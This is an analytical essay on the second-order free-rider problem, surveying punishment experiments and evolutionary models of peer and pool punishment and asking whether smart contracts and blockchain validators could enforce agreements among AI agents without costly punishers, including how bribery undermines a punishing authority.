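# Who Punishes the Validators? Validator Collusion and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem

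## Punishment as a public good, and punishment by program

The second-order free-rider problem is a puzzle in economics and evolutionary biology about who will do the punishing. A group that shares some benefit, such as an irrigation canal, can discourage shirking by punishing it. But punishing takes time, money or nerve, and the better behaviour that follows helps everyone in the group, including members who punished nobody. So each member does best when somebody else punishes. If everyone leaves it to others, nobody punishes and the shirking resumes.

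A program on a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger behind Bitcoin and other digital currencies, can hold someone's money and take it away if they break an agreement, without another person having to punish them. AI agents, software that carries out tasks and makes deals with little supervision, could use such programs to enforce their agreements with each other. But people and their computers still have to run the blockchain, and somebody has to notice the violation and record it. Whether this solves the second-order free-rider problem or only shifts it to different people depends on how burdensome that work is and why they would do it.

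### A game with five players

Economists study the problem with the public goods game. In the version Sigmund (2007) describes in *Punish or perish?*, six players receive $10 each and decide whether to put it into a common pool. The experimenter triples the pool and divides it equally among all six, so each contributor gets back half of what they put in. A stricter version, with simpler arithmetic, gives contributors nothing back from their own money.

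Suppose five players, Ann, Bo, Cal, Dee and Ed, can each contribute 1 or keep it. The experimenter triples each contribution and divides it equally among the other four players, so each of them receives 0.75. If all five contribute, each pays 1 and receives 3, for a net gain of 2. If nobody contributes, everyone gains 0. If only Ed keeps his money, he still receives 3 and pays nothing, while each of the others pays 1 and receives 2.25, for a net gain of 1.25.

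Ed earns more by keeping his money, whatever the others do. If *k* of them contribute, he gains 0.75*k* by keeping his money and 0.75*k* − 1 by contributing, so contributing always costs him 1. The same is true for the other four. If all five look after only their own income, each ends up with 0, but each would have gained 2 if everyone had contributed. Ed is a first-order free-rider, someone who enjoys the shared benefit without contributing to it.

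In an added stage, the players see who contributed and may fine one another. In many experiments of this kind, a fine costs its target three times what it costs the person who imposes it. *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* adopts this ratio from earlier studies, which had found it high enough to raise cooperation. At this ratio, any player can pay 0.2 to take 0.6 from Ed, with both sums going back to the experimenter. After one fine, Ed still has 2.4, more than the 2 he would have had by contributing. A second fine leaves him with 1.8, so he would have done better to contribute.

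| Group of five | Free-rider gains | Contributor who fines gains | Contributor who does not fine gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | – | 2 | 2 |
| One free-rider, nobody fines | 3 | – | 1.25 |
| One free-rider, two players fine | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| One free-rider, four players fine | 0.6 | 1.05 | – |
| Four free-riders, one player fines them all | 0.15 | −1.8 | – |

Suppose Ann and Bo do the fining and Cal and Dee don't. Ann and Bo finish the round with 1.05, and Cal and Dee finish with 1.25. If Ed contributes next time, all four gain 0.75. Cal and Dee are second-order free-riders, people who contribute to the shared benefit but leave the cost of punishing to others.

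Ann may still come out ahead if the group stays together, since her 0.2 helps to bring her 0.75 in every later round. She would rather pay than let Ed go on as before, though she would much rather Cal paid. In a large group she gains less. With 61 players, the experimenter divides each tripled contribution among 60 people, so Ed's reform is worth only 0.05 a round to each, and Ann needs four rounds of good behaviour from him to recover her 0.2. If she never meets him again, she recovers nothing, and her fine is altruistic punishment, which means punishing a cheat at a cost that the punisher's own gain does not repay.

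### From selective incentives to evolution

The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that rational individuals will not serve their group's interest unless each of them faces a separate reward or penalty. In *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver (1980) asked who would supply these incentives, and pointed out that supplying them is a collective action too. She also noticed that a reward costs its giver money when people respond to it, while a punishment costs money only when they don't, so a threat that works is nearly free. This difference matters a good deal for automatic fines.

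In *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*, Toshio Yamagishi (1986) studied the question in the laboratory. Players could pay into a fund used to fine low contributors, and many did. Researchers now call this arrangement pool punishment.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1992), in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, moved the problem into evolutionary theory, in which behaviours spread because those who practise them do better. They found that punishment can persist when an individual punisher gains more from the reformed behaviour than they lose by punishing, as Ann does in the small, lasting group. They also found that a strategy of punishing both free-riders and anyone who fails to punish can persist in groups of any size if the penalties are severe enough. However, this mechanism can stabilize any behaviour, useful or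 not. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* later tested this idea with a game in which contributing was inefficient for the group, and found that punishment did help enforce the bad norm.

The table shows why punishers have trouble both getting established and lasting. In its bottom row, a single punisher among four free-riders contributes 1, pays 0.8 to fine all of them and ends up with a loss of 1.8, while each free-rider still gains 0.15, so nobody would copy the punisher. Once punishers are common, free-riders cannot spread, because a lone free-rider earns 0.6 while each punisher earns 1.05. But Sigmund explains that contributors who never fine anyone can still spread by chance, since they earn 2 like everybody else when there are no free-riders. Whenever a free-rider appears, these contributors earn 1.25 and the punishers 1.05. Over time the punishers become too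 few to deter anyone, and free-riders replace both them and the contributors who saved on fines. *When Punishment Pays* says that punishment, far from explaining cooperation in groups, seems to replace one conundrum with another.

Fining Cal and Dee for their idleness is an obvious remedy, but somebody must also pay to impose those fines. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017) describes an endless regress in which solving the second-order problem creates a third-order problem, and so on. Sigmund argues that the higher levels still matter, even though a group full of strict punishers rarely has anyone to punish. When occasions to punish are rare, people who would shirk on them go undetected, and their numbers can drift upward until the system fails. He adds that experiments had found no evidence that people engage in such higher-order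 punishment.

### People who punish anyway

Theory of this kind predicts very little punishment. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) designed an experiment in which people could not profit from punishing others, and they punished anyway.

Their participants played in groups of four. Each had 20 money units and could put any number of them into a common project. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6 and shared it equally, so a contributor got back 0.4 of each unit. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook figure based on the study, describes how players in the rounds with punishment then saw what each group member had contributed and could give up one unit to take three away from another member. Participants played six rounds with this option and six without it, and groups differed in which condition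 came first.

After each round, the experimenters formed new groups in which nobody met a former partner, and the participants knew this. A player who fined a low contributor could hope to make him contribute more, but only that contributor's future partners would benefit. Gächter (2014), in *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order*, calls this the "perfect stranger" design, and it is why the punishment is called altruistic.

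Contributions rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over the rounds without it. When players could punish at first and then lost the option, cooperation collapsed almost immediately. The further someone's contribution fell below the group's average, the more the others fined them. Gächter reports that in an earlier experiment, which he and Fehr published in 2000, people regrouped at random each round contributed about 58 percent of the maximum with punishment and 19 percent without it. In groups that stayed together, the figures were 85 and 38 percent. In Sigmund's summary, contributions climb to almost 100 percent even among people who never meet again, which seems high compared with these averages.

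Gächter concludes that the second-order problem is less of an issue in practice than in theory. People seem to punish impulsively, out of anger, without calculating much about the future, so they don't go through the reasoning that keeps Cal and Dee idle. This is a convincing account of what happens in the laboratory, but it makes cooperation depend on anger, and Gächter reports that people punish less when punishing costs them more. One angry person may also not be enough. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, groups of ten played a game in which no single person's fine was large enough to deter a free-rider, so several had to act together.

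The impulse to punish may matter less outside the laboratory. Ozono and colleagues cite an anthropological survey which found that individuals in small-scale societies very rarely punish free-riders themselves. Punishment can also reduce the income it is meant to protect. Sigmund notes that average income in the 2002 experiment was usually lower in the rounds with punishment, although he expects the loss to shrink once most players cooperate and the fines become only a threat.

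AI agents make it look even less safe to rely on anger. An agent that its owner has set to keep costs down would behave like Cal, because it has no reason to spend money punishing a stranger's misconduct unless somebody has deliberately given it one.

Paying people to punish can undermine cooperation. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes an experiment with 950 participants in which one player received $20 to keep or split evenly with another. A third player could take $5 or $10 from the first, whichever choice the first had made. Some of the first players learned that the third would receive a bonus for punishing. The set-up suggests why such a bonus would destabilize cooperation, as the title reports, because splitting fairly offers little protection from a punisher who earns money by fining anyone. A paid punisher therefore needs a rule that ties the pay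 to a real offence.

### Punishment by program

A blockchain can supply such a rule. It is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. New entries are added in batches, called blocks, and each block contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone can detect a change to an old entry. Because no bank keeps a master copy, the participants need a procedure for agreeing on the next block.

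On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain that runs programs, this work is done by validators, who check, propose and vote on blocks. Anyone can become a validator by depositing money, called a stake, which they can lose for misconduct. The protocol, the rules that all the computers follow, picks one validator at a time to propose a block, and the others vote on it. A block is final once validators with two thirds of the total stake have backed it through the required votes. Reversing a final block would expose a large part of the total stake to confiscation.

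If a validator signs two contradictory votes, the two signatures prove the offence. Once they are on the chain, the protocol automatically confiscates some of the validator's stake. This is called slashing, and it doesn't depend on anyone getting angry or deciding how much to take.

Ordinary users can write similar penalties into a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them by rule. All the validators run the same program on the same inputs and get the same result, so a debtor cannot block a payment by refusing to sign for it. However, a smart contract has access only to information on the chain, and it runs only when someone sends a transaction and pays a fee for it.

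Suppose five AI agents take the place of Ann and the others. They work for five different firms, and each has agreed to clean one part of a large dataset and deliver it by Friday. An agent loses 1 by cleaning its part, and each of the other four gains 0.75. This is the same public goods game, so each agent has the same reason to let the others do the work.

Before starting, each agent locks a deposit of 1.2 in a smart contract. Each must post a signed fingerprint of its file on the chain by Friday and send the file to the others. The contract contains a test that any acceptable file passes. For one week after the deadline, anyone may submit evidence of a breach, either a signed file that fails the test or a missing fingerprint. If the evidence is valid, the contract destroys the offender's deposit. If no one submits valid evidence that week, it returns the deposit.

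An agent that delivers nothing now ends up with 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, less than the 2 it would have gained by doing its share. Ed faced the same 1.8 when Ann and Bo fined him, but they each paid 0.2 to do it, and here no agent pays for a fine. If all five deliver, the contract returns every deposit, and the agents lose a few fees and the use of their money for about a week.

### The four acts behind one fine

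When an agent does fail to deliver, the fine still requires people or their software to do four things.

1. **Someone detects the breach.** One of the recipients has to open the file and run the test, or look for the missing fingerprint.
2. **Someone submits the evidence.** The evidence has to reach the contract in a transaction, with a fee, before the week runs out.
3. **Validators include it in a block.** The proposer of a block chooses among the waiting transactions, and one that every proposer leaves out has no effect.
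4. **Validators finalize the block.** Until enough of them have voted, the block can still drop out of the chain and take the fine with it.

The deposit deters shirking only if all four acts in this sequence are likely to happen. If *p* is the probability that they all do, an agent that shirks expects 3 − 1.2*p*, which is below 2 only when *p* is greater than five sixths, or about 83 percent. If each act happens 95 percent of the time, independently of the rest, all four happen about 81 percent of the time, so shirking has the higher expected payoff. A larger deposit lowers the required probability, to 50 percent for a deposit of 2, but no deposit deters shirking if one of the acts never happens.

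Detecting an offense and submitting the evidence look much like the old free-rider problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the two steps together cost 0.1. One report is enough, so punishment costs less than it did for the human players, who needed two fines at a total cost of 0.4. But the contract destroys the deposit, so the reporter gains nothing from it, and each of the four wronged agents would prefer that another one reported. If they all wait, the offender collects 3 and gets its deposit back. The contract could instead pay the reporter part of the deposit. It would pay only for valid evidence, so a reporter could not profit by accusing an agent that had delivered, as a player could under a bonus for punishing anyone at all.

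The validators who include the evidence and finalize the block, however, have no part in the bargain. They don't use the cleaned data and lose nothing when part of it goes missing. The hopeful view is that the arrangement works because of this indifference. Validators process transactions for a living, and the report pays its fee like any other transaction, so the fine goes through without anyone having to care about it. On this view, punishment no longer needs a public-spirited punisher and costs only a transaction fee.

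A validator can leave out a transaction that reports an offense, and it may do just as well with a block that omits the report. A validator's earnings depend on fees, rewards and the risk of slashing, and nobody set those amounts with a dataset and five agents in mind. When the offender is itself a validator, its fellow validators have to include the evidence against it.

The cost of punishing has vanished if everyone who performs these four acts would do so anyway, for their own profit, even when an offender would like them not to. If any of them would do better by not acting, the cost has passed to them, and the contract, like Ann's group, needs somebody prepared to bear a cost for the others' benefit or somebody to punish the one who won't.

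## Evolutionary models in which a shared fund does the punishing

A group can deal with reluctant punishers by collecting their money before anyone misbehaves. In this arrangement, called pool punishment, members pay into a fund or institution that does the punishing, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. Ann and Bo instead used peer punishment, fining a cheat themselves after the offence. A smart contract is more like pool punishment than peer punishment, because the members set it up in advance and nobody has to volunteer to punish when someone cheats. Models of punishment funds therefore give a good idea of what automatic punishment needs to last.

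Most of this work starts from the model in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011). The paper's standard example is Ann's game, with the same group size, contribution and multiplier.

### Five ways to play

A player can follow one of five strategies. Contributors put in 1 and never punish. Free-riders put in nothing. Non-participants stay out of the game and earn a fixed 1 by doing something else. Fund-payers give 0.7 to a punishment fund before the game and then contribute. Peer-punishers contribute and then spend 0.7 to fine each free-rider in the group 0.7.

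The fund takes 0.7 from each free-rider for every member who has paid into it, so a free-rider among four payers loses 2.8. Sigmund and colleagues studied a version that fines only free-riders and one that also takes the same amount from contributors who have not paid into the fund, which is second-order punishment.

| Group of five | Fund-payer gains | Contributor who does not pay gains | Free-rider gains |
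|---|---|---|---|
| Five payers | 1.3 | – | – |
| Four payers and one non-paying contributor, whom the fund ignores | 1.3 | 2 | – |
| The same group, but the fund fines non-payers | 1.3 | −0.8 | – |
| Four payers and one free-rider | 0.55 | – | 0.2 |
| One payer and four free-riders | −1.7 | – | 0.05 |

Five players who pay into the fund gain 1.3 each, while five plain contributors would gain 2 each. The payers bear this loss in every round, even if nobody ever cheats, whereas peer punishers lose nothing when there is nobody to punish.

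Strategies spread by imitation, and players don't plan ahead or care about fairness. The model has a population of, say, 100 players, and each player's income is an average over random groups of five. Now and then a player compares incomes with another and may switch to the other's strategy, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*·*d*)), where *d* is how much more the other earns and *s* is how closely players attend to income. If Ed earns 0.2 and meets a payer who earns 1.3, he switches with a probability of 75 percent when *s* is 1, and almost certainly when *s* is 10. Rarely, a player tries a strategy at random.

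### Why it helps to pay in advance

Sigmund and colleagues name two old obstacles to fining people like Cal. One is the infinite regress of punishers, and the other is neutral drift, in which non-punishers multiply by chance while everyone contributes. A single Cal in a population of 100 peer-punishers has a 1 in 100 chance of being copied by the whole population, after which free-riders can move in unopposed. Resolving to fine non-punishers as well does not help the peer-punishers, because when there are no free-riders, they never catch Cal declining to fine one.

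Because players pay into the fund before the contributions begin, everyone can see that Cal hasn't paid, even in a group where no one cheats. He also earns −0.8 while the payers earn 1.3, so the number of players like him tends to fall instead of drifting.

The regress stops for a different reason. Once members have paid into the fund, they have no further act of punishment to shirk. *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2013) describes a link between the levels of punishment. An institution that already prosecutes free-riders can also prosecute tax evaders at little extra cost, and if it does both automatically, the second level does not need a third to sustain it.

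### Where the population ends up

When players rarely try a new strategy at random, each new strategy either dies out or spreads to everyone before the next one appears. The population is therefore nearly always uniform, and it jumps from one uniform state to another. This makes the long-run result fairly easy to work out by hand, at least when players always copy whoever earns more.

In the simpler case without peer punishment, the fund fines only free-riders. A single free-rider among contributors earns more than everyone else, so free-riding takes over. Everybody then earns 0, so the first player to opt out and earn 1 attracts imitators, until nobody takes part. A lone contributor then finds no partner and also earns 1, so contributing is equally likely to die out or gain a second follower. Two contributors can play together and earn 2 each, which draws the others in. A lone fund-payer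 has the same chance of gaining a follower, since two payers earn 1.3 each, still more than they would by opting out.

The population therefore moves from non-participation to contributors half the time and to fund-payers the other half. If fund-payers take over, contributors, who save the 0.7, soon displace them, and free-riders then displace the contributors. Every cycle includes contributors, free-riders and non-participants, but only half of the cycles on average include fund-payers. The population spends the same average time in a state on each visit, so the long-run frequencies of contributors, free-riders, non-participants and fund-payers are 2:2:2:1.

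Fining non-payers changes only one step. When everyone else pays and earns 1.3, a contributor who doesn't pay now gets −0.8, a free-rider gets 0.2 and a non-participant gets 1. None of them can spread, so once everyone pays, the population stays that way, and the frequencies become 0:0:0:1.

The next table gives the share of time that punishers dominate a population of 100, calculated from the formulas of Sigmund and colleagues.

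| Punishment available | Fines on free-riders only | Fines on non-punishers too |
|---|---|---|
| Fund only | Fund-payers 14% | Fund-payers 100% |
| Peer punishment only | Peer-punishers 94% | Peer-punishers 94% |
| Both | Peer-punishers 95%, fund-payers 0.3% | Fund-payers 100% |

Peer punishment does well on its own here, despite the drift, because peer-punishers dominate the population for a long time before chance removes them. But the percentages understate its fragility. In simulations where players tried a random strategy about one time in a hundred, cooperation under peer punishment broke down, while the fund that fined non-payers withstood far more experimenting. Sigmund and colleagues write that "Efficiency is traded for stability," since the fund prevails over peer punishment even though it leaves everyone poorer.

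### An exit and an honest fund

These results require that players be free to stay out. Sigmund and colleagues find that free-riders take over if everyone has to play. A lone fund-payer then faces the same problem as a lone peer-punisher, losing 1.7 while each free-rider gains 0.05. In *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, Boyd and Mathew (2007) discuss an earlier model that also lets players stay out. They explain that without this option, punishers might still spread by luck, but usually after a very long wait. With it, free-riding drives players out of the game, and a few cooperators can start again among people who have stopped playing.

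The outside income must also be above 0 in the example, or nobody would leave a group of free-riders, and below 1.3, or nobody would join a group of fund-payers. Sigmund and colleagues concede that this restricts where the model applies. Nobody can opt out of breathing polluted air, for example, though blockchain users can at least sell their holdings or move to a fork.

The assumption that the fund punishes faithfully is easier to overlook, and it matters more. The equations simply subtract 0.7 from an offender's income for every member who paid into the fund. Nobody has to find the offender or collect the money, so nobody can ignore an offence, keep the proceeds or take a bribe. Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that they did not specify how the fund is set up or "who guards the guardians". They prove that people who care only about their own income can come to pay for honest enforcement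 and to make one another pay for it. They assume that the enforcement is honest, and the open question about a smart contract is whether validators would enforce it honestly.

### A fine larger than the fee

Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, removed the exit option and placed the players on a grid. Each player has four neighbours, takes part in five overlapping groups of five, and copies neighbours who earn more. Payers give the fund a fee of 1. Free-riders owe the fund a full fine, and contributors who don't pay the fee owe a fraction of that fine because their offence is smaller.

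In one pair of simulations, the fraction was a half, and Perc set the full fine at 1.99 in the first run and 2.01 in the second. Non-payers therefore owed 0.995 or 1.005, just under or over the fee. The two runs looked alike for the first hundred steps. By 10,000 steps, non-payers had wiped out the payers in the first run, and the reverse had happened in the second. Some free-riders survived in both.

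Perc seems to give the population's grid structure too much credit for solving the second-order problem. The fee and the fines don't depend on a player's neighbours, so a payer earns more than a non-payer in the same spot exactly when the fine exceeds the fee, as would also be true in an unstructured population. The grid matters more in the contest with free-riders, where neighbouring contributors benefit one another. Such a structure still doesn't make fines on non-payers unnecessary. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, a fund that fines only free-riders cannot rid such populations of free-riding when the multiplier is smaller than the group size.

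Perc also compared the fees the fund received with the cost of fining every offender. The fund could stay solvent with up to half the population free-riding, but never while any players who contributed but did not pay the fund survived, because they survived only where they had driven out the payers. In this model an insolvent fund keeps fining at full strength, although real enforcers tend to stop when they are not paid. Perc suggests that loans or lobbying might cover the shortfall.

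### People who pay for a police force

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons*, tested the Sigmund model on 100 people in groups of five. In each round a player could stay out and receive €0.40, or join and contribute either €0.50 or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and shared them among those who had joined. In six groups, players could pay €0.50 to fine another player €1. In another six, they could pay a €0.50 tax to a "police", which took €1 from each free-rider for every taxpayer. Players in the remaining eight groups had both options. After some practice, each group played 25 rounds, and from round 11 contributors who had not punished faced the same fines as free-riders.

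In the eight groups with both options, a majority paid the police tax in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds, and there was no round in which three members of a group used peer punishment. Where the police were the only option, the figure was 83 percent, although with just six groups this could be chance. The model was less accurate about peer punishment. It had predicted that peer-punishers would prevail when they had no rival, but a majority punished in only 27 percent of the last ten rounds, probably because there was hardly anyone to punish. Before round 11, the groups with both options used the police slightly more than peer fines, although the model had predicted the opposite.

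The police were as wasteful as the theory predicted. Average earnings fell by about a third, to roughly €0.51 a round. When five players all contributed and paid the tax, each earned €0.55, only €0.15 more than by staying out. Without the tax, each would have earned €1.05. Traulsen and colleagues remark that a group would have gained by giving up its police and relying on peer punishment. But a player who stopped paying the tax while the other four kept paying faced a fine of €4.

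The experimenters introduced the fines on non-payers, so the players never had to agree to them. People who rarely punish non-punishers might seem unlikely to want an authority that does. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, see a circularity here, since a fund that punishes people for not supporting it relies on a rule that people should support it, and the models do not explain where that rule comes from.

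Hilbe and colleagues let people choose in a similar game with a cheaper authority. The players were 125 first-year biology students at the University of Kiel, in 25 groups of five. One taxpayer was enough to establish the authority, which fined players €1 for each offence. The taxpayers split its cost, which was €0.45 if it fined only free-riders or €0.50 if it also fined tax evaders, plus €0.05 for each taxpayer.

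Without a fine for evasion, this tax is a volunteer's dilemma, in which someone should pay but each player hopes someone else will. Hilbe and colleagues calculate that self-interested players would each pay about 26 percent of the time, leaving the group without any authority in 23 percent of rounds. In the practice rounds, fines on tax evaders raised the share of players who contributed from 61 to 97 percent and average earnings from €0.63 to €0.86. The same fines had lowered earnings in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, probably because each additional taxpayer in that experiment cost the group another €0.50, while additional taxpayers in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment mostly shared a fixed cost.

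For the last 15 rounds, ten groups used "foot-voting", in which each player chose an authority every round and played only with those who had chosen the same one. The other fifteen groups each held a single secret ballot that bound everyone to the end. Twelve of these fifteen voted for fines on tax evaders. In eight of the ten foot-voting groups, most players at first chose the authority without such fines, though all ten groups had earned more with them. Foot-voters averaged €0.64 a round, compared with €0.86 in the ballot groups. The foot-voters slowly learned to choose the authority with fines. About 20 percent of them did so in the first five rounds and 55 percent in the last five.

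Hilbe and colleagues suggest that people accept a restriction more readily when it binds others too. The ballot also committed the students for 15 rounds, which may have made them think further ahead, and the design cannot separate the two effects. The experimenters' software carried out the vote's result and collected every fine, so the students were choosing between two authorities that could not be corrupted.

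### Making do with a few punishers

A punishment fund may work without everyone paying into it. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) studies the Sigmund game with all 65 strategies that its rules allow, including support for a perverse fund that fines people for contributing. When players could not see which funds existed, perverse funds never became common, but they helped free-riders spread, and cooperation fell by about 6 percent.

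When players could see the funds before deciding, cooperation became much more secure. The population settled into a mixture of fund-payers and opportunists, who contribute only if someone in their group has paid for a fund that fines free-riders. Paying costs 0.7 and brings the payer a gain of 2 that the group would otherwise miss, but only if none of the other four members has paid. If a share *x* of the population are opportunists, this happens with probability *x*⁴, so the two strategies do equally well when 2*x*⁴ = 0.7, or when *x* is about 77 percent. With the remaining 23 percent paying, about 73 percent of groups have a fund. This result does not depend on fining the opportunists or on letting players leave the game.

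This result differs from Perc's, in which payers and non-payers could not coexist, because Perc's fund fines everyone whether or not a particular player pays. No single payment decides the outcome in his model, but one often does in García and Traulsen's groups of five. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) warn more generally that conclusions about cooperation can change with the strategies a modeller happens to include, as they have in the history of this game.

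In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) model how a minority of punishers can sustain cooperation without a fund. Their groups have 18 members and last for 25 rounds on average. At the start, anyone willing to punish can signal it by giving up the equivalent of one and a half contributions, once. Those who signalled then cooperate and punish only if enough others signalled too. A lone punisher therefore loses only what they gave up to signal, which is much less than they would lose by punishing a whole group of free-riders alone. Punishing together also reduces the punishers' total loss. In the main example, four punishers acting together each lose a sixteenth of what a lone punisher would, so their combined loss is a quarter as large.

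Signalling must reduce the signaller's payoff, or bluffers would claim to be punishers, enjoy the good behaviour that followed and leave the punishing to others. People who never signal but contribute when they see enough signals don't cause this problem, because they replace members who would neither contribute nor punish, and the number of punishers stays about the same. As with the fund, a punisher earns a return only in groups that just meet the required number of punishers, and such groups are common enough to keep some punishers in the population. When four of 18 members must be punishers, groups obtain about two thirds of the gains that stricter requirements would bring.

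Coordination makes it easier for punishment to start, but starting is still difficult. If groups form at random, rare punishers nearly always find themselves alone and lose the cost of their signals. They can spread if they meet one another slightly more often than by chance. Boyd and colleagues set this extra similarity within groups at 0.07, an estimate of average relatedness in human foraging groups. This was enough when a contribution produced four times its cost and punishment required no more than four punishers, but not when a contribution produced only twice its cost. AI agents are not kin, but a group of them running the same model could be far more alike than a human foraging group.

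### Punishing by refusing to help

Group members can punish a free rider by refusing to help him, which requires less sacrifice from them than penalizing him directly. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) adds a second stage to the public goods game, in which one randomly chosen member at a time needs help and each of the others can provide it. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. Everyone starts in good standing. Those who fail to contribute to the public good lose their standing for life, and those who refuse to help someone in good standing lose theirs until they next help such a person.

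The key strategy is that of the Shunner, who contributes, helps people in good standing and refuses to help anyone else. When Ed needs help and Ann refuses him, he loses 2 and she saves 1. Cal, who contributes and helps everyone, gives up that 1 to help Ed. Failing to punish now leaves a person worse off, so nobody gains by leaving the punishing to others. Even in a population without free-riders, people sometimes fail to help by accident and fall briefly into bad standing, which gives Shunners a small, steady advantage over people like Cal. In the fund models, by contrast, the absence of offenders let peer-punishers drift away.

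Free-riders cannot spread as long as a person gains more from mutual aid than they lose by contributing. In Panchanathan and Boyd's main example, with groups of 100 and about 20 occasions for help, the gain is about 18 and the loss is 5. This condition does not depend on the benefit of the public good, so shunning can uphold a useless or harmful custom just as firmly, as Boyd and Richerson had found for direct punishment. Shunning also has trouble getting started where people already help one another without asking who contributed. The first few Shunners refuse to help their neighbours, who conclude that the Shunners are unhelpful and stop helping them. The Shunners lose more from the missing aid than they save by not helping.

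Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objects that the model leaves out people who contribute to the public good and then help nobody, and shows in a simplified version that cooperation breaks down once they appear. Panchanathan and Boyd's rules do penalize such people, who lose their standing by refusing to help. But the penalty depends on everyone knowing who refused whom and whether the refusal was justified, and the model assumes that every member knows every other member's full history.

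Someone has to gather that knowledge, and Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, point out that people can free-ride on this work too. They propose giving a bad reputation in advance to anyone who doesn't pay for the assessment system, which is the same method the punishment fund uses. Reputations can also conflict, and Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, find that when people belong to groups of different sizes, a good reputation in the smaller group often undermines cooperation in the larger one.

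When AI agents deal with each other on a blockchain, the record of who delivered and who didn't can be public and easy to consult, which removes part of the work of assessment. But the record is attached to accounts, so an agent that can open a new account at any time can abandon a bad reputation and return in good standing.

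## What bribery does to a punishing institution

*Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) replaces the honest fund of the Sigmund model with an authority that takes bribes. It keeps the five types of player and adds a briber, who contributes nothing and pays the authority a fee to escape its fines. Fund-payers can then no longer take over the population permanently, and heavier fines make things worse.

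### A small fee to escape a large fine

The population of 100 and the groups of five work as before, and the fund payment and each peer-punisher's fine are still 0.7. The bribe is half that, 0.35. For every fund-payer in a group, the authority takes an amount *B* from each member who has neither paid nor bribed it, including the peer-punishers.

Suppose Ed bribes the authority while the other four pay into the fund. He collects 3 from their contributions, hands over 0.35 and keeps 2.65. In a group where all five pay, each earns 1.3, so bribery spreads through a population of fund-payers. A larger fine doesn't stop Ed because he never pays it. Once everyone bribes, nobody contributes, each player loses 0.35, and players would do better by free-riding or staying out.

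Ed does badly among peer-punishers, because bribing the authority doesn't stop them from fining him. Four of them together take 2.8 from him, which leaves him with −0.15, while peer-punishers in a group without offenders earn 2 each. Bribery therefore can't get started while peer-punishers make up the population. But the authority fines peer-punishers for not paying into the fund, and large enough fines drive them out.

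When there is one fund-payer among 99 peer-punishers, each peer-punisher has a 4 in 99 chance of landing in the fund-payer's group, so the authority takes an average of 4*B*/99 from each. The fund-payer gives up 0.7. If *B* is below about 17.3, the fund-payer earns less than the peer-punishers, and fund-paying cannot spread. Above that, the peer-punishers earn less and start to copy the fund-payer. Bribers can then exploit the fund-payers who have replaced the peer-punishers. Above a second threshold of about 42.1, a lone fund-payer among free-riders also earns more than they do, because the average fine exceeds the 1.7 that the fund-payer spends on the contribution and the fund.

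The table gives the percentage of time each type fills the population in the long run. "Strong" means a very large *B*. The last column adds a hybrid type, who pays into the fund and also fines offenders in person.

| Type of player | Weak fines | Strong fines | Strong fines, with hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Free-riders | 1.9 | 11.4 | 0.6 |
| Non-participants | 1.9 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
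| Fund-payers | 0.9 | 35.2 | 2.0 |
| Peer-punishers | 93.5 | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| Bribers | 0.9 | 19.3 | 1.1 |
| Hybrids | – | – | 95.0 |

Players who contribute to the common pool make up the whole population about 95 percent of the time under weak fines, but 49 percent of the time under strong fines. Fund-payers are the most common type under strong fines, but they pay for an authority that the bribers have bought.

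Abdallah and colleagues conclude that a weaker central authority works better. This holds in their model mostly because a weak authority has little effect there. Fund-payers fill the population less than 1 percent of the time, and peer-punishers do the punishing. The result is close to the 94 percent that peer-punishers reached in the Sigmund model when there was no fund.

The fines also have to be very large before they do harm. At the lower threshold, a free-rider in a group with four fund-payers would owe about 69 times the contribution he withheld. The threshold rises with population size, because a single fund-payer meets a smaller share of a larger population. With 1,000 players, *B* would have to reach about 175.

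The main text and the supplement give the same lower threshold, but one of the simulations doesn't fit it. Abdallah and colleagues show cooperation deteriorating in a run with "severe" punishment, for which they set the fine, *B*, at 7. By their formula, that is too weak to dislodge peer-punishers. The run also assumes an income of 1 for staying out, while the supplement assumes 0.1. The calculated frequencies are better evidence for the argument than this run.

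The bribe also stays at 0.35 however large the fine becomes, which is odd because a real official would surely ask for more. But a player who can earn 1.3 honestly will not pay a bribe above 1.7, so an official who wants to keep receiving bribes has to charge less than that. With any bribe below 1.7, a briber still earns more than the fund-payers, so the fund remains vulnerable.

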